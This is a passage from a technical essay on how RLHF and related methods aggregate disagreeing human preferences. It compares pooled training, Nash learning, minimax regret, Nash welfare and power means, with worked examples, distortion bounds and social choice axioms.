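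The theorem assumes unlimited data and rewards that are linear in a fixed set of bounded features. It also assumes that one reward can reproduce the pooled mixture exactly, which fails in the circular example above. Chakraborty and colleagues call it an impossibility result, but what it rules out is a pooled policy that suits a distinctive group as well as that group's own best policy would. It doesn't show that some other single policy would do better, and a developer still needs a rule for choosing one. (Chakraborty and colleagues choose max-min.)

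### A test with simulated annotators

Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. They trained a single reward model on the pooled comparisons, varied the ratio of the groups, and measured how often the model predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Mean of the two | Mean weighted by the ratio |
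|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10:1, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Three quarters of the decline in accuracy happens between 1:1 and 2:1. This is expected because accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, so the prediction for the minority becomes wrong as soon as the majority determines the ranking of a disputed pair.

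The last column is not in the paper but follows from the other figures. It shows the model's accuracy when tested on the same mix of people that supplied the training data. Accuracy at 10:1 is 0.689, slightly higher than at 1:1, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy would not notice that the model had stopped predicting the minority's preferences.

These annotators were simulations that followed written instructions, and they probably disagreed much more sharply than women and men, or different age groups, did in the demographic studies. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how large the effect is among real users.

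A smaller experiment with GPT-2 shows that pooling can fail a minority even when the groups hardly conflict. In 80% of the comparisons, the simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews, and in the other 20% they preferred short ones. Neither group cared much about the other's criterion, so short positive reviews would have suited both. The model trained on the pooled data wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

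### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Distortion is the standard measure of how far pooling can fall short of maximising average utility. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 4 may deliver only a quarter of the average utility that was possible.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for populations in which everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each person has their own Bradley–Terry model and chooses x over y with probability σ(s·[u(x) − u(y)]), where s sets how sharply choices respond to utility. (The paper uses β for s, but here β is already the weight on the KL penalty.) At s = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 99.3% of the time.

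The last row of the table with M fits this setup with s = 10. Suppose y₁ is worth 0.1 to the majority and nothing to the minority, and y₂ is worth 1 to the minority and nothing to the majority. Average utility is then 0.07 for y₁ and 0.30 for y₂, so a method that always gives y₁ achieves less than a quarter of the best average.

No method can avoid such losses altogether. If each person supplies one comparison, then even with infinitely many people the distortion is at least

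(s/2) · (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ)

or about s/2 when s is large. It is 2.5 at s = 5 and 5.0 at s = 10. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population that hides its best response. At s = 5, for instance, let 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.5% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones then balance, and every pair of responses splits the population evenly. The special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the data points to it. If each person makes several comparisons, a clever method might use the pattern of answers to find it. The bound still holds for any method that gives no more than an equal share of probability to a response that loses to every other by majority, as standard RLHF does.

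*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) achieves this bound exactly by replacing the reward model with a game between two policies. Both policies answer the same prompt, and the first one's payoff is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer. The goal of training is the equilibrium, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. In the circular example above, the equilibrium policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time. Without a KL penalty, the method is equivalent to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. It is unrelated to Nash welfare, though both are named after John Nash.

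The proof that its distortion is only about s/2 is short. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and its average slope between 0 and s is ℓ = (σ(s) − ½)/s. It follows that, for any two responses x and y,

Pr(x preferred to y) − ½ ≤ s · [¼·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)]

where U is average utility over the population. Now let the equilibrium policy play against the policy with the highest average utility. It wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side, averaged over their answers, is at least zero. The right-hand side must then be at least zero too, and the best average utility can be at most 1/(4ℓ) times that of the equilibrium policy. This ratio is the same expression as the lower bound. A limit on how far policies may move from the starting model changes nothing, as long as it applies to both players.

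This guarantee applies to the average and does not specifically protect minorities. With only two responses and no KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives the response that wins more than half of the pooled comparisons, which is y₁ in the example with s = 10.

For standard RLHF without a KL constraint, Gölz and colleagues show that distortion is at least about s and at most of order s². The upper bound is weaker because the Borda winner only has to do well against an average candidate. The proof must therefore compare both the winner and the truly best response with that average, and each comparison can add a factor of up to about s/2 to the bound. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

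With a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in s. In one example, nearly everyone values response z at 1, y₁ at 1/s and y₂ at 0, while a tiny minority values only y₂. The developer's comparisons almost always include z. Both y₁ and y₂ nearly always lose to it, but y₂ loses slightly less often because of the minority, so it gets a higher reward than y₁. This would be harmless if the trained policy could give z, but the starting policy almost never does, and the constraint prevents training from changing that. RLHF therefore produces y₂ rather than y₁. At s = 10, a minority of one person in 4,400 is enough to cause this, and the average utility of y₂ is then about 440 times lower than that of y₁. Pooling can thus harm the majority, as it does here, or a minority, depending on which comparisons the developer collects.

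### Is standard RLHF really that bad?

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a response partly from the same research group, including Haghtalab, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution that supplies the responses people compare and the starting policy. In the construction above, z appears in almost every comparison but almost never in the starting policy's answers.

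Oko and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that clips rewards so that no response receives an extreme score. In what they call a representative regime, its distortion grows roughly as s·B, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is of order s, which is the best any method can do up to a constant factor.

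Both results are correct, because Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch between the distributions and explicitly left open the case with no mismatch. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that some loss is unavoidable when the distributions differ, but that it stays moderate unless they differ extremely. The practical advice for developers is to collect comparisons between responses the starting model would give, rather than reuse comparisons between other models' answers.

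That advice is in tension with Zhang and colleagues' finding that candidates drawn from a single model rarely include what people with traditional values prefer. Adding responses those people prefer increases the mismatch, but a developer who leaves them out will not learn what those people were missing, even if the trained model gets close to the best average utility within reach of the starting model. The increase in mismatch should be modest because B is a logarithm. Making a response ten times as common among the candidates as in the model's own answers adds only about 2.3 to the log ratio.

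### Pooling as a randomly drawn annotator

We can learn little from worst cases about how pooling affects each person in an ordinary population. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, a model trained by pooled RLHF has exactly the same effect on everyone's welfare as a procedure that answers each query by drawing an annotator at random and following that person's choice.

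In this setup, each query is a choice between two responses, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of the responses' features. The total utility a person gets from a model therefore depends only on the average features of the responses it chooses. When training reaches its optimum, these averages equal those of the annotators' choices, so each person gets the same utility from the model's choices as from the annotators', whatever their weights. The averages match only over all queries together, so the model may still answer a particular query quite differently from a random annotator.

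On this account, a minority that supplies 10% of the labels in effect decides 10% of the queries, which is much better than being outvoted every time. But the theorem assumes that the model picks each response as often as the fitted reward predicts people would, and that training and use involve the same mix of queries. Developers usually optimise harder than the first assumption allows. In the earlier example with 75 annotators against 25, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 almost eliminated the minority's response. Whether a minority gets its proportional share or almost nothing can therefore depend on the weight of the KL penalty, which developers seldom think of as a question of fairness.

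A proportional share can also be a poor outcome on average. If annotators always choose their favourite and label every query in the same proportions, the procedure becomes what voting theorists call a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its worst-case distortion has no upper limit. This again happens when a small group with a very strong preference disagrees with a large majority whose preference is weak. Gölz and colleagues get finite bounds because they keep everyone's utility between 0 and 1, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues set no cap and measure utility relative to choosing at random.

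The bad case didn't arise in the four datasets the researchers examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and the Community Alignment comparisons of chatbot answers. The random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best average utility in all four, which suggests that pooling usually comes closer to averaging than the theoretical examples imply. However, they inferred the strength of people's preferences from the consistency of their choices, which can make careless people look indifferent.

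Pooled RLHF still left some of the 2,387 individual annotators from Community Alignment worse off than a model that picked between the two responses at random. The policy with the highest average utility did too, so better averaging would not have removed the harm.

### Repairing the average

Several researchers have tried to make pooled training recover average utility after all. Shirali and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, take the average reward across types of user as the right target for a single policy, and correct for the variation between types. If d is a person's utility gap between two responses and d̄ is the population average of d, then for small differences between people

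average of σ(d) ≈ σ(d̄) + ½ · σ″(d̄) · variance of d

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Pooled training observes the left-hand side and treats it as σ(d̄). A developer who can estimate the variance can subtract the extra term. This requires knowing which answers came from the same annotator.

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues doesn't need such records. Standard training fits a reward to how often each response wins. The sign estimator instead picks a reward that puts the winner ahead in as many comparisons as possible, so it doesn't matter whether a response wins 55% or 95% of the time. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are symmetric, meaning that a departure in one direction is as likely as an equally large one in the other. Two responses with the same average utility then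 each win half of their comparisons, and if one has a higher average, it wins more than half.

In a test on simulated users modelled on real people, without imposing symmetry, the method reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° with standard training to 41°. It also reduced the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from 12% to 8%.

Symmetry rules out the case of a mild majority and an intense minority. In every row of the table with M, y₁ wins more than half of the pooled comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it first, even at M = 10. The variance correction doesn't reliably help in this case either, because it assumes that people differ only a little. A method that recovered average utility perfectly would switch to y₂ in the last two rows. In the first row, where both groups care equally, it would give y₁ every time, and the minority's regret would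 be 1, which is everything it had at stake.

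## How does the rule choose differently from averaging, max-min and Nash welfare?

Even a training method that recovered average utility exactly would apply only one of several possible rules for settling disagreement. The example from the first section shows what the others would choose. Responses P, Q, R, S and T are worth 10, 7, 6, 4 and 1 to group A; 2, 7, 6, 4 and 9 to group B; and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1 to group C. The groups make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the population, and their ceilings are 10, 9 and 4. In the table, U is a group's utility from a response, and bold marks each rule's choice.

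| Rule | Score of a response | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.7·U_A + 0.2·U_B + 0.1·U_C (highest wins) | **7.5** | 6.5 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Max-min | Smallest of U_A, U_B, U_C (highest wins) | 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** | 1 |
| Nash welfare, one factor per group | U_A × U_B × U_C (highest wins) | 20 | 98 | **108** | 64 | 9 |
| Nash welfare, one factor per person | U_A^0.7 × U_B^0.2 × U_C^0.1 (highest wins) | 5.76 | **6.18** | 5.60 | 4.00 | 1.55 |
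| Minimax regret | Largest of ceiling − U (lowest wins) | 7 | **3** | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Relative regret | Largest of (ceiling − U)/ceiling (lowest wins) | 0.78 | 0.50 | **0.40** | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The per-person version of Nash welfare is the geometric mean of everyone's utilities, which gives the same ranking as their product.

### Why the choices differ

Averaging picks P because group A, which prefers P, supplies 7 of P's 7.5 points. If the three groups counted equally, averaging would pick Q, as minimax regret does, since Q's utilities add up to 16 and P's to 13. The two rules therefore disagree in this example only because averaging weights groups by size. They can also disagree when all groups count equally. Suppose A were three separate groups with identical utilities, each counting as much as B or C. The totals would be 33 for P and 30 for Q, so averaging would pick P, because a sum lets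 moderate gains to several groups outweigh a large loss to one. The largest regrets would not change, so minimax regret would still pick Q.

No response gives group C more than it gives A or B, so the lowest utility is always C's, and max-min picks S because it is the best response for C. Moving from Q to S raises C's utility by 2 and lowers A's and B's by 3 each. C's utilities are low because none of the responses pleases C much. Minimax regret compares each group's utility with its own ceiling, the most that any response gives it, which is 4 for C. Under Q, C is 2 short of its ceiling and A is 3 short, so A has the larger regret.

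The same difference appears in ordinary statistical prediction. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, fit one linear regression to several groups. If βₖ is the best coefficient for group k, and predictors have variance 1, the group's average squared error under a shared coefficient θ is

(θ − βₖ)² + σₖ²

where σₖ² is the error that remains even with the group's own best coefficient. A rule that minimises the worst group's error can end up serving only the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict. For example, take two groups with best coefficients 0 and 2 and unavoidable errors 5 and 0. The worst error is smallest at θ = 0, where the first group has an error of 5 and the second has 4. The second group gets no consideration, although the first group's error is entirely unavoidable. In a regret, σₖ² cancels, and minimising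 the larger regret gives θ = 1, halfway between the groups.

Mo and colleagues show that, with more coefficients and predictors that vary in the same way in every group, the minimax regret solution is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the groups' best solutions. Distance is measured by prediction error. Averaging instead gives the centre of gravity of those solutions, which moves towards the larger groups. The ball's centre depends only on the groups at its edge, so one unusual group outside the ball can move it, even though a thousand more groups inside would not.

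Max-min and Nash welfare both favour equal utilities, but minimax regret does not. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average is 2 in both cases. Nash welfare and max-min choose the equal response. Minimax regret ranks the two equally, because under either response one half gets its best outcome and the other half falls 1 short of its own. The rule favours equal shortfalls from each person's own best outcome, which is compatible with large and permanent differences in how well off people are.

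Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, use both worst-case utility and worst-case regret to train agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They recommend maximising the worst utility when the outcome must never fall below some threshold, as with casualties in surgery, and minimising the worst regret when the aim is to avoid doing much worse than was possible. For groups of users, this suggests using max-min for harms that are equally serious for everyone and regret for matters of taste, where a low score may only mean that a group finds every answer dull.

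Nash welfare responds to proportional changes in utility. Moving from Q to R raises C's utility by half, from 2 to 3, and lowers A's and B's by a seventh each. In the per-group version, this multiplies the product of utilities by 1.5 × (6/7)², or about 1.10, so R ranks above Q. The per-person version counts the gain for 10% of people and the loss for 90%, which gives a factor of 0.91, so Q ranks above R. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a geometric mean reduces the influence of users with much higher values than others. Relative regret also selects R, because it divides each group's shortfall by its ceiling. Under Q, C's shortfall of 2 is half of its ceiling, while A's shortfall of 3 is only 30% of its ceiling.

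### What randomising changes

A policy may choose among responses at random, and the best such lottery can be better than the best single response. Randomizing doesn't help under averaging, because a lottery's average utility is an average of the responses' scores and can't exceed the highest of them. It doesn't help under max-min here either, since S already gives C the highest utility it can get. Under Nash welfare with one factor per group, R remains the best choice. If Q replaces R a fraction t of the time, the product becomes (6 + t)²(3 − t) = 108 − 9t² − t³, which is below 108 for any t above zero. With one factor per person, the best lottery gives Q 62% of the time and P 38%.

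For minimax regret, the best lottery is the mixture from the first section, seven parts Q to one part P, with a largest regret of 2.625. To see that no other lottery does better, take a weighted average of the regrets of A and B, with weight 5/8 on A and 3/8 on B. This average is

- 3/8 × 7 = 2.625 for P,
- 5/8 × 3 + 3/8 × 2 = 2.625 for Q,
- 3.625 for R, and 5.625 for S and T.

Every lottery therefore has a weighted average regret of at least 2.625. Its largest regret can't be smaller than that average, so it is also at least 2.625.

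Such weights always exist when the numbers of groups and responses are finite. Villin and colleagues show this for the equivalent problem of maximising the worst utility. Any randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and the weighted utility is linear in both the mixture and the weights. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest worst utility that any policy can achieve therefore equals the highest weighted utility achievable under the least favourable weights. The same argument applies to regret because subtracting fixed ceilings preserves this linearity.

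So once lotteries are allowed, each rule amounts to averaging with its own weights for the groups. The next table gives the weights for the example. Relative regret here uses a lottery over three responses that leaves every group about 35% below its ceiling.

| Rule | Best lottery | Utilities of A, B and C | Weights on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | P | 10, 2, 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
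| Max-min | S | 4, 4, 4 | At least 0.67 on C |
| Nash, per group | R | 6, 6, 3 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |
| Nash, per person | 62% Q, 38% P | 8.1, 5.1, 1.6 | 0.46, 0.21, 0.33 |
| Minimax regret | 87.5% Q, 12.5% P | 7.4, 6.4, 1.9 | 0.63, 0.38, 0 |
| Relative regret | 70% R, 22% Q, 8% P | 6.5, 5.9, 2.6 | 0.38, 0.13, 0.50 |

Minimax regret gives C no weight. The rule makes A's and B's regrets equal, and C's regret of 2.125 is below that shared level, so a small change in what C wants would not affect the choice. C ends up with less than half of the most it could get. A developer who finds this unacceptable would need relative regret or Nash welfare, which give C between a third and a half of the weight.

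With two groups and two responses, if group A prefers the first response by a and group B prefers the second by b, the rule gives the first with probability a/(a + b), and each group has a regret of ab/(a + b). Each group gets its preferred response in proportion to what it has at stake, whereas averaging would always choose the same response.

A language model can achieve this without randomising, because regret is averaged over prompts. If users ask eight questions equally often, each with the same structure as the example, the model can give the P-type answer to one and the Q-type answer to the other seven. Each group's average regret will then be the same as under the lottery.

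### What must be comparable between groups

All of these calculations treat C's 4 and A's 4 as the same amount of something. How much of this a rule needs is an old question in social choice theory. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow had proved that no acceptable rule exists if one knows only how each person ranks the options. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework from rankings to numerical utilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, three kinds of comparison might then have meaning:

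- **Levels:** whether A is better off under one option than B is under another.
- **Units:** whether A's gain from a change is larger than B's loss.
- **Zeros:** whether a person's welfare is above or below a point that means the same for everybody.

Sen's test changes the numbers but keeps all the meaningful comparisons the same. If a rule then chooses differently, it was using information that the numbers did not really contain. The next table applies two such changes to group C. The first adds 5 to all of its utilities and the second multiplies them by three. The last row divides each regret by the group's range (its highest utility minus its lowest) instead of by its ceiling.

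| Rule | Original | C's utilities + 5 | C's utilities × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | P | P | P |
| Max-min | S | Q | Q and R tie |
| Nash, per group | R | Q | R |
| Nash, per person | Q | Q | Q |
| Minimax regret | Q | Q | R |
| Regret ÷ ceiling | R | Q | R |
| Regret ÷ range | R | R | R |

Adding 5 makes C the best-off group under R and S, so max-min stops favouring it. Under the per-group version of Nash welfare, moving from Q to R now raises C only from 7 to 8, proportionally too small a gain to offset what A and B lose. C's regrets don't change, so minimax regret still picks Q. Multiplying by three instead raises C's regret under Q from 2 to 6, so minimax regret picks R, whose largest regret is 4. It picks R for any multiplier between 2 and 6, and S for any above 6. The Nash products for all five responses triple, so their order doesn't change.

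Some rules keep their choice in the table only because the changes are small. Adding a constant never changes which option averaging picks, but averaging depends on units and would no longer pick P if C's utilities were multiplied by more than ten. The per-person Nash rule depends on where zero is, but adding 5 to the utilities of a group with a tenth of the population isn't enough to change its choice.

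Averaging and minimax regret thus need the same information, a common unit of utility without a common zero. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) proved that any rule using only this information must rank options by total utility if it meets three conditions. It must treat everyone alike, always prefer an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, and rank any two options using only people's utilities for those two. This means ranking by the plain sum over groups if each group has one voice, and by the population average if each person has one.

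The theorem does not apply to minimax regret because the rule violates the condition about pairs. Its ranking of Q against R depends on the ceilings, which depend on P, T and S. Rules that satisfy the condition about pairs and always respect unanimous preferences can use only the utility levels of the options they compare, a result known as welfarism. Kevin Roberts published a weak form of this result in 1980, and *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* (Hammond, 1996) made a small correction to it. Minimax regret is not welfarist in this sense, so adding or removing an option can change how it ranks the rest.

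Max-min requires comparable levels but not comparable units. The worst-off group stays the worst off if one applies the same increasing function to everyone's utilities, however unevenly it stretches them. Leximin is max-min with ties broken in favour of the second-worst-off group, then the third, and so on. In the last column of the table above, it would choose Q, because the second-lowest utility is 7 under Q and 6 under R. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that the theorem yields leximin instead of the sum if one assumes comparable levels instead of comparable units and adds two further mild conditions. They conclude that the whole difference between the two rules comes from which comparisons one allows.

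Nash welfare doesn't need a common unit, but it does need positive utilities and a non-arbitrary zero for each group. A shared but arbitrary zero is not enough. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if a rule covers all possible utilities and is unaffected when each person's unit changes or everyone's zero moves together, it is also unaffected when each person's zero moves separately. Utilities would then not be comparable between people at all, and if the other conditions of Arrow's theorem hold, only dictatorship is left.

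Regret divided by the range needs neither a common zero nor a common unit, because it sets each group's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. It isn't a dictatorship, since it also breaks the condition about pairs. If welfare is the satisfaction of a person's desires, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, then getting one's favourite option means the same for everyone, which would support this scaling. Critics reply that this rewards expensive tastes. A simpler objection for a language model is that a group that barely cares about the difference between five answers would count as much as one for which it matters a great deal.

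### What learned rewards can supply

Developers learn rewards from comparisons instead of observing utilities. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards for a prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged, so they can't determine that constant. As the first section explained, an added constant cancels in a regret. This holds even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt, because every policy faces the same prompts. The constant doesn't cancel in max-min, so the max-min choice can depend on accidents such as how the developer initialised each reward model. The same constants affect Nash welfare, which has a further problem because learned rewards are often negative. The product of two negative rewards is positive and grows as both groups become worse off.

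With DPO, the constant for each prompt is β log Zₖ(x), where Zₖ(x) is the normalising term for group k's policy. Chidambaram and colleagues leave it out and write the regret as

Rₖ(π) = average of β log[πₖ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] under πₖ − average of β log[πₖ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] under π

A developer can calculate both terms by sampling responses and looking up their probabilities under the group's own policy and the starting policy. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* defines regret for a single response and uses the same cancellation.

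Max-min can still be used if the constants are fixed by convention. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) assumes a known baseline policy and requires its average reward to be the same for every objective. Max-min then maximises the smallest gain over the baseline, so an added constant no longer matters. But the choice now depends on the baseline. If the baseline gives all five responses in the example equally often, R wins, with every group at least 0.4 better off. If it always gives S, S wins, because C already gets its highest possible reward and any change would make C worse off. If it always gives P, P wins, because the same is true of A.

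Mo and colleagues find the same bias towards the baseline in regression. If two groups' best coefficients are 1 and 3 and the baseline is 0, the rule that maximises the smallest improvement on the baseline chooses 1, the group solution nearest the baseline, while minimax regret chooses 2. If the baseline were already ideal for one group, the first rule would always choose the baseline. In language model training, the natural baseline is the starting model, so this version of max-min would protect whichever groups that model already suits.

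Units are harder to set than zeros, because learned rewards also reflect how consistently a group answers. Suppose the utilities in the example are correct, but C's annotators respond three times as sharply to differences in utility as the others do. The developer will then learn rewards for C that are three times as large as they should be. As the table of changes shows, minimax regret will pick R instead of Q, and the developer can't detect the error from the comparisons. The developer could set the scale by assuming that all groups are equally consistent, but has little reason to believe this when one group consists of experts and another of hurried contractors.

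More flexible models of annotators don't remove the problem. *MixDPO* (2026) lets the sensitivity of choices vary from person to person and estimates the distribution from data. This describes the variation better than a single number, but someone whose choices are very sensitive may care more or may only be more careful. *PEBS* (2026) notes that annotators also use rating scales differently, so ratings are similarly ambiguous. If a developer corrects for all such differences, the ratings will lose information about how strongly people feel as well as the effects of their rating habits.

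Separating the two requires another kind of evidence. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time a person takes over a comparison can indicate how strongly they feel, but a quick answer may not mean the same thing in every group. A developer could also report which response wins when one group's scale is doubled or halved. In the example, Q still wins when C's scale is halved and ties with R when it is doubled.

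Averaging across groups and minimax regret both need a common unit, so this requirement is no reason to prefer averaging. Minimax regret is more sensitive to errors in scale, though. If a group has 10% of the population, an average gives a mistake about its scale a weight of only one tenth, but the same mistake can change which group has the largest regret.

### Two routes from the average to the worst group

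A developer may want a compromise between averaging and a rule that looks only at the worst-off group. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) treats welfare functions, Nash bargaining and group-robust methods such as worst-group regret as one branch of alignment research. This branch contains two families of compromises, which both start at averaging but end at different worst-group rules.

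Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2026), in *Leave No One Undermined*, study the family based on regret. They consider a government that knows how different groups respond to a programme but can't treat the groups differently, for legal reasons or because of cost. A developer with one policy for all users is in much the same position. They choose the policy that minimises

average over people of (regret)^α

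for some α of at least 1. At α = 1 this is the average ceiling minus the average utility. The average ceiling is 9.2 in the example and doesn't depend on the policy, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average utility. P wins with 9.2 − 7.5 = 1.7. As α grows, large regrets count for more and more, and in the limit only the largest matters.

In the example, the single response with the lowest score changes from P to Q when α passes about 1.6. With lotteries, the change is gradual, and the best policy gives P all of the time at α = 1, 36% of the time at α = 2 and 12.5% in the limit. More generally, Kitagawa and colleagues prove that when the choice is between treating and not treating, the best policy at α = 1 treats everyone or no one, apart from ties. Above 1, it treats a fraction of people if some groups would gain from the treatment and others would lose.

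Their main illustration is a mentoring programme in Germany that was beneficial on average. It improved the job prospects of disadvantaged adolescents but harmed those from better-off families.

| Share of adolescents treated | Regret of disadvantaged group | Regret of better-off group | Average regret | Best policy when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | α = 1 |
| 88% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.14 | α = 2 |
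| 82% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 | α = 3 |

The table leaves out the limit, but we can calculate it from these figures. In the limit, the programme treats roughly 75% of adolescents and the two regrets are equal, at about 0.17. Going from α = 1 to the limit lowers the larger regret by about a quarter and raises the average regret by more than a third. Kitagawa and colleagues interpret α as a dislike of unequal regret, and measure that inequality with an index economists use for incomes.

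The other family works with utilities directly. It consists of power means,

M_ρ = (w₁U₁^ρ + … + w_K U_K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where wₖ is the weight of group k and ρ is at most 1. At ρ = 1 this is the average. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is Nash welfare, and as ρ goes to minus infinity it becomes the lowest utility. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, use this family to combine the predicted opinions of several people. With population shares as weights, the best single response in the example is P for ρ above about 0.25, Q between there and −1.2, R down to about −7.9, and S below that.

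The two families therefore agree over part of their range. A developer who uses a power mean with ρ = 0 or ρ = −1 would pick the same single response as minimax regret, though for different reasons. Group sizes lose their influence at the extreme of both families. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a power-mean rule for choosing whose preferences to collect. If exactly one allocation maximises the lowest utility, a sufficiently negative ρ selects it whatever positive weights people have.

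Power means with ρ strictly between minus infinity and 1 require more of the utility scales than either endpoint does, because they depend on where zero is and, except at ρ = 0, also require all groups to share a unit. Ding and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty because their "utility" measures how accurately the training labels represent a person's preferences, which has the same natural range for everyone. They still add 0.5 to each person's score to keep it away from zero, and the amount added affects how strongly the rule favours people with low scores. The regret family requires only a common unit, at any α.

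### How often the rules disagree

These rules choose differently among the five responses in the example, but they may disagree much less often in real choices. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on safety scenarios built from six classic two-player games, compares the sum of the players' payoffs, max-min and Nash welfare measured from each player's lowest payoff. All three identify the same best outcomes in 90% of the scenarios. The exceptions all come from the game of Chicken, where mutual cooperation often has the same total payoff as an outcome in which one player gives way. The two outcomes then tie on the sum, while the other two rules choose cooperation. However, the comparison doesn't include regret, and games with two players and a handful of outcomes give the rules few chances to differ.

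Bakker and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule matters in practice. Groups of British participants wrote down their opinions on political questions, and a language model wrote 16 candidate consensus statements. A second model predicted how far each person would agree with each candidate, and a welfare function used these predictions to pick the winner. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the welfare function and found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement. This is probably partly because the model wrote all 16 candidates to win general agreement, and every rule will choose a statement that comes close to pleasing everybody. The choice of rule can change the outcome only if the candidates include responses that some groups like much better than others do.

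## Which social choice axioms does the rule satisfy?

Social choice theorists test rules against axioms, which are requirements that a rule should meet in every case. Several of the axioms below come from decision theory, where the columns of a table are possible states of the world. The theorems still hold if the columns are groups of people instead, but an axiom that seems reasonable for one person facing uncertainty may then need a different defence.

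### Unanimity

The weak Pareto axiom forbids a rule from choosing a policy when another policy is better for every group. Minimax regret satisfies it. Each group's ceiling stays the same whichever policy the developer picks, so a policy that gives every group more utility lowers every group's regret, including the largest.

The strong Pareto axiom also forbids choosing a policy when another is better for some group and worse for none. Minimax regret can violate this axiom. In the running example, a new response Q′ worth 7 to A, 7 to B and 1 to C would match Q except that C likes it less. The regrets are 3, 2 and 2 under Q, and 3, 2 and 3 under Q′. Only the largest regret counts, so the two responses tie and the rule permits Q′.

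*Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (Nakamura, 2025) uses an intermediate axiom, which requires every chosen option to satisfy weak Pareto and at least one to satisfy strong Pareto. Minimax regret satisfies this axiom. Among the tied policies, any with the highest total utility satisfies strong Pareto. If another policy helped some group and hurt none, it would also be tied and would have a higher total, which is a contradiction.

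A developer can get strong Pareto by breaking ties lexicographically, as leximin does. Q then beats Q′ because its second-largest regret is 2 rather than 3. The 2024 proposal for language models makes the Pareto problem worse by counting negative regret as zero. Two policies that both beat every group's benchmark then tie, even if everyone prefers the same one.

These proofs assume that the developer knows the groups' utilities, but learned rewards can violate unanimity before anyone applies a rule to them. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues about reward models that score each response as a weighted sum of fixed features. For a broad class of training losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, some population exists in which every annotator prefers one response to another but the fitted reward ranks them in the opposite order. This can't happen when each response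 has its own free score, because Borda scores respect unanimity. With shared features, one set of weights must fit all the comparisons, and weights that fit many contested pairs better may misrank a unanimous pair. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer reward models.

Fitting a separate reward for each group removes the problem if the members of each group share the same preferences. Members of a demographic group mostly don't, so every group's fitted reward could contain the same error. Minimax regret could then choose a response that everyone likes less than another one.

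### Equal treatment and group size

Minimax regret treats groups equally, since reordering them doesn't change the largest regret, but it can treat people unequally. Suppose one person, who forms a group alone, prefers X to Y by 3, while 99 others form a second group and prefer Y to X by 2. If the policy must always give the same response, the rule picks X. If the lone person then swaps preferences with one of the 99, the population as a whole holds the same preferences, but both groups now favour Y on average, so the rule picks Y. Equal treatment of groups amounts to equal treatment of people only when each person is a separate group.

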